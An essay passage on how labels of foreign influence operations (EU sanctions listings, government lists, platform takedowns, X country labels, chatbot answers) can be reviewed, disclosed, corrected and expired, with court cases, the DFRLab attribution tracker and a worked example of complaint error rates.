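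According to IEU Monitoring, the RT France ruling also requires reasons precise enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision, and for a court to review it. A few lines of reasons can meet that test without including the evidence. WSWS (2025), a socialist site that campaigns against the sanctions, reports that the Council's evidence on Hüseyin Doğru, a Berlin journalist, consisted of a few posts by him and his outlet, Red Media. The Council rejected his lawyers' objection in September 2025. If the file contained nothing else, it could show what he had published but not that he had an arrangement with Moscow.

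Judges have so far done little to settle how much evidence a listing needs under the 2024 rules, and none seems to have ruled yet on the merits of one. Lester (2026), in *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*, reports that the court dismissed Xavier Moreau's challenge in March 2026 because he filed it after the time limit of about two months. The court did not decide whether he belonged on the list.

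Cases under other EU sanctions rules suggest that even a successful court challenge may change little. Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev's February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026) describes a businessman accused of ties to the Belarusian government. The court found that the Council had relied on outdated evidence and failed to prove that he had met the country's president in 2023. He stayed under sanctions because the Council had already listed him again on the same basis. In November 2026 the EU's highest court confirmed that the 2023 sanctions on the Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc were void, but The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026) reports that he too remains on an updated list.

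Receiving evidence late is not necessarily grounds for lifting sanctions either. eucrim's *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia* summarises the case of a businessman, OT, who received the evidence file too late. The court agreed that this was a breach but left the sanctions in place because he had not shown that seeing the file earlier would have changed the outcome, which is hard to show when the decision was made in private.

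### Labels that come without a penalty

Most labels do not trigger a sanction or a suspension, and the people they describe have far fewer ways to respond.

Twitter could dispute the US State Department's 2020 list of accounts supposedly linked to China, but the journalists and Canadian officials on the list had no formal way to do so. An American labeled by the US government can request documents under freedom of information law, though intelligence is usually exempt. Federal law generally bars defamation claims against the government.

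Someone named in a research group's report can ask for a correction or sue for defamation. A lawsuit costs money, and a report that describes "a network of 600 accounts" may not identify anybody clearly enough to support one. Appealing to the group's concern for its reputation is more useful, since a group that depends on the trust of journalists and funders has a reason to correct a documented mistake.

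Users can appeal a ban to the AI company that imposed it, but outsiders can't check how the company interpreted the prompts that led to the ban, because those are in its private logs. A firm that an AI company names publicly, as Anthropic named the French agency LKM Company, has slightly more recourse. French law gives people and organisations named online a right of reply, though enforcing it against a Californian company would be slow.

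A chatbot may call a local activist a foreign agent in a private conversation that the activist never hears about. Another user who asks the same question may get a different answer, so there is no fixed text to correct. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in 2025. The court noted that the journalist had not believed the answer and that OpenAI warned users about errors. Someone who believed a false answer about the activist might decide not to hire them, and neither person would know there was an error to report.

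Developers could reduce the problem by having a chatbot repeat only labels it can trace to a publisher, and give the publisher's name, the date and any later correction. The chatbot would still repeat the publisher's mistakes, but the activist would know whom to ask for a correction.

### Scrutiny by outsiders

Outside experts can test a label even when the people it describes cannot. Their main obstacle is that publishers tend to give their conclusions without the grounds for them. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, which introduces Pamment and Smith's study, notes that platforms typically name a culprit when they take down an operation but rarely share the evidence.

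Before the 2020 US election, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab created the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker. The lab collected allegations of foreign interference that governments, companies, journalists and researchers had made publicly. It scored each allegation against 18 true-or-false statements about the source's credibility, its objectivity, the evidence it offered and its transparency about how it had reached its conclusion.

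Yes-or-no statements make the scoring easy to check, because a critic can dispute one answer without rejecting the whole score. But the total measures how well somebody has supported an allegation in public, not how likely it is to be true. An agency with an intercepted order from a foreign ministry would score poorly if it published only one sentence, while a company could score well by publishing pages of charts about accounts that merely agree with Russia. The lab also makes its own attributions, which somebody else needs to score. In 2018, it listed reasons to suspect Ian, the British man whom others took for a Russian bot.

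Platforms used to share takedown data, which let outsiders test the finding itself. Twitter released its data through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of researchers it had approved. The group received the data on the six Chinese and Iranian networks on 26 October 2022, and within a week two research teams had published an analysis that discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution. DiResta notes that the team at Stanford also examined operations by Pentagon-linked contractors, which is some evidence that it did not look only at its own government's rivals.

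Outsiders can also filter allegations before anyone acts on them. During the 2020 election, the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent 15 relevant tips to a partnership that DiResta helped run. The partnership checked them and passed only nine to platforms, which made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent. DiResta published these figures to rebut an accusation of censorship and has a stake in them, but linked to the full documents.

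The arrangement depended on goodwill. Musk bought Twitter the day after the October 2022 release, and DiResta describes X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts as the company's first public takedown in years. Smith and colleagues report that platforms restricted researchers' automated access to their data in 2024 and 2025.

### Two corrections

In 2019, Twitter issued an unusually clear correction, saying that it had initially misidentified 228 accounts as connected to Russia and that further investigation had let it associate them more confidently with Venezuela. It did not present the new label as certain. It also did not describe the new information, so outsiders could not judge whether the second attribution was better than the first. Anyone who had already counted the accounts in a study of Russian operations would have had to notice the correction and redo the work.

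X's automatic country labels show that a label is much harder to correct when software applies it to everyone at once. Soon after the launch, X stopped showing the country where an account was created because the data on older accounts were unreliable. X also warned that travel or a VPN could affect the displayed location, marked some accounts that appeared to use a proxy, and let users show a region instead of a country.

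These measures were sensible ways to deal with errors in bulk, but they did less for individuals whom X had located wrongly. X's label placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland, and Israel's foreign ministry cited it as a sign that his reporting was fake. He replied with a video of himself among ruined buildings. Readers can learn from a general warning about VPNs that some labels are wrong, but they cannot learn from it that his is one of them.

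Withdrawing a label can also make it harder to refute false claims about it. A widely shared screenshot supposedly showed the US Department of Homeland Security's account as based in Israel. X's head of product said the feature had never displayed a location for government accounts of that kind, but readers could not look up the old page to check. A dated public record of each label would have answered the question.

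### The case against disclosure

The strongest reason to withhold evidence is that the people who ask for it may be running the operation. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Concord Management, one of Yevgeny Prigozhin's companies, with funding the Internet Research Agency. The company hired American lawyers and gained a defendant's right to see the evidence, while Prigozhin stayed in Russia. Prosecutors told the court in 2019 that somebody had posted altered files from the case online to discredit the investigation. They dropped the charge against the company in 2020, arguing that a trial would expose sensitive methods and was unlikely to lead to anyone being punished.

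Disclosing evidence can teach operators how to avoid detection, even when nobody tampers with the evidence. If a platform tells them that a shared phone exposed them, they will buy more phones. An agency that quotes an intercepted message may lose the source that supplied it.

Lawsuits are a further risk. Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected with Russia's influence apparatus to challenge regulators' decisions and account removals in court. They say open-source investigators should consider, among other things, the risk of being sued or personally targeted before naming anyone. A university or small charity may stay silent about a correct finding because it cannot afford to defend it in court.

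None of this justifies withholding everything, since secrecy would harm Marta as well as the operators. A publisher can instead show some people more than others.

| Who | What they see | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Each claim, its probability and the kinds of evidence behind it | "Coordination: likely, based on private records of posting times" |
| The person labelled | The facts about their own account | Her login countries, and the posts whose timing matched others' |
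| An independent reviewer | The whole file, including how the platform detected the accounts | Devices and logins for all twenty accounts |

Smith and colleagues suggest something like the top row. A publisher could use their grid of evidence types and sources to show that it relied mainly on, say, open-source contextual evidence, without revealing any particular item. This would be easy to do, and readers would know whether a label rests on login records or on opinions. The middle row reveals little if the complainant, Marta, is honest, because she knows where she logged in from.

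The bottom row needs reviewers whom neither side controls. They could work for a dispute settlement body, a court or a university, provided that the publisher can't choose them for each case or dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. One precedent comes from British courts, where in some national security cases a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns.

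Labels that were once right can become wrong as accounts change hands, people move and contracts end. A statement that an account "is run for" a government should therefore expire after a fixed period unless the publisher confirms it again. The finding that a firm ran the account in 2025 can stay in the record, with its date. EU sanctions already work roughly like this, since they lapse if the governments do not renew them. But renewal can become a habit, so an expiry date protects people only if renewal requires fresh evidence. Swissinfo's *EU extends sanctions against Jacques Baud* reports one renewal, and Gutseriev's relisting repeated grounds that a court later rejected.

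### Where these answers fall short

Graded disclosure relies on each complainant knowing about only one account. If a single operator runs all twenty accounts, he can submit twenty complaints and reconstruct most of the file. A reviewer could give only approximate times and places, but that would also make it harder for Marta to spot the newspaper story that explains the timing.

Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. Marta's advocate would know that the platform relied on posts at seven in the evening, but could not ask her what happened at that time.

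Complaints are also a poor guide to how many labels are wrong. At the hypothetical error rate of 1%, the 13,000 suspended accounts would include 130 innocent users and 12,870 operation accounts. If a fifth of the innocent users and 2% of the operation accounts complain, reviewers receive 26 justified complaints and about 257 unjustified ones. With only about 9% of complaints justified, overworked staff could become dismissive of all of them. The other 104 innocent users never complain, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of suspensions. At that error rate, a sample of 500 would contain about five mistakes, enough to show that there is a problem but not to find most of the people affected.

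The hardest part of correcting a label is probably reaching everyone who saw or heard about it. The Washington Post could add corrections to its own articles about Hamilton 68, but not to every post, speech and conversation that had drawn on them. A platform knows which accounts it showed a label to, so it could send each of them the correction. But it could not reach people who saw only a screenshot, or Marta's neighbours who heard about the label at the market.
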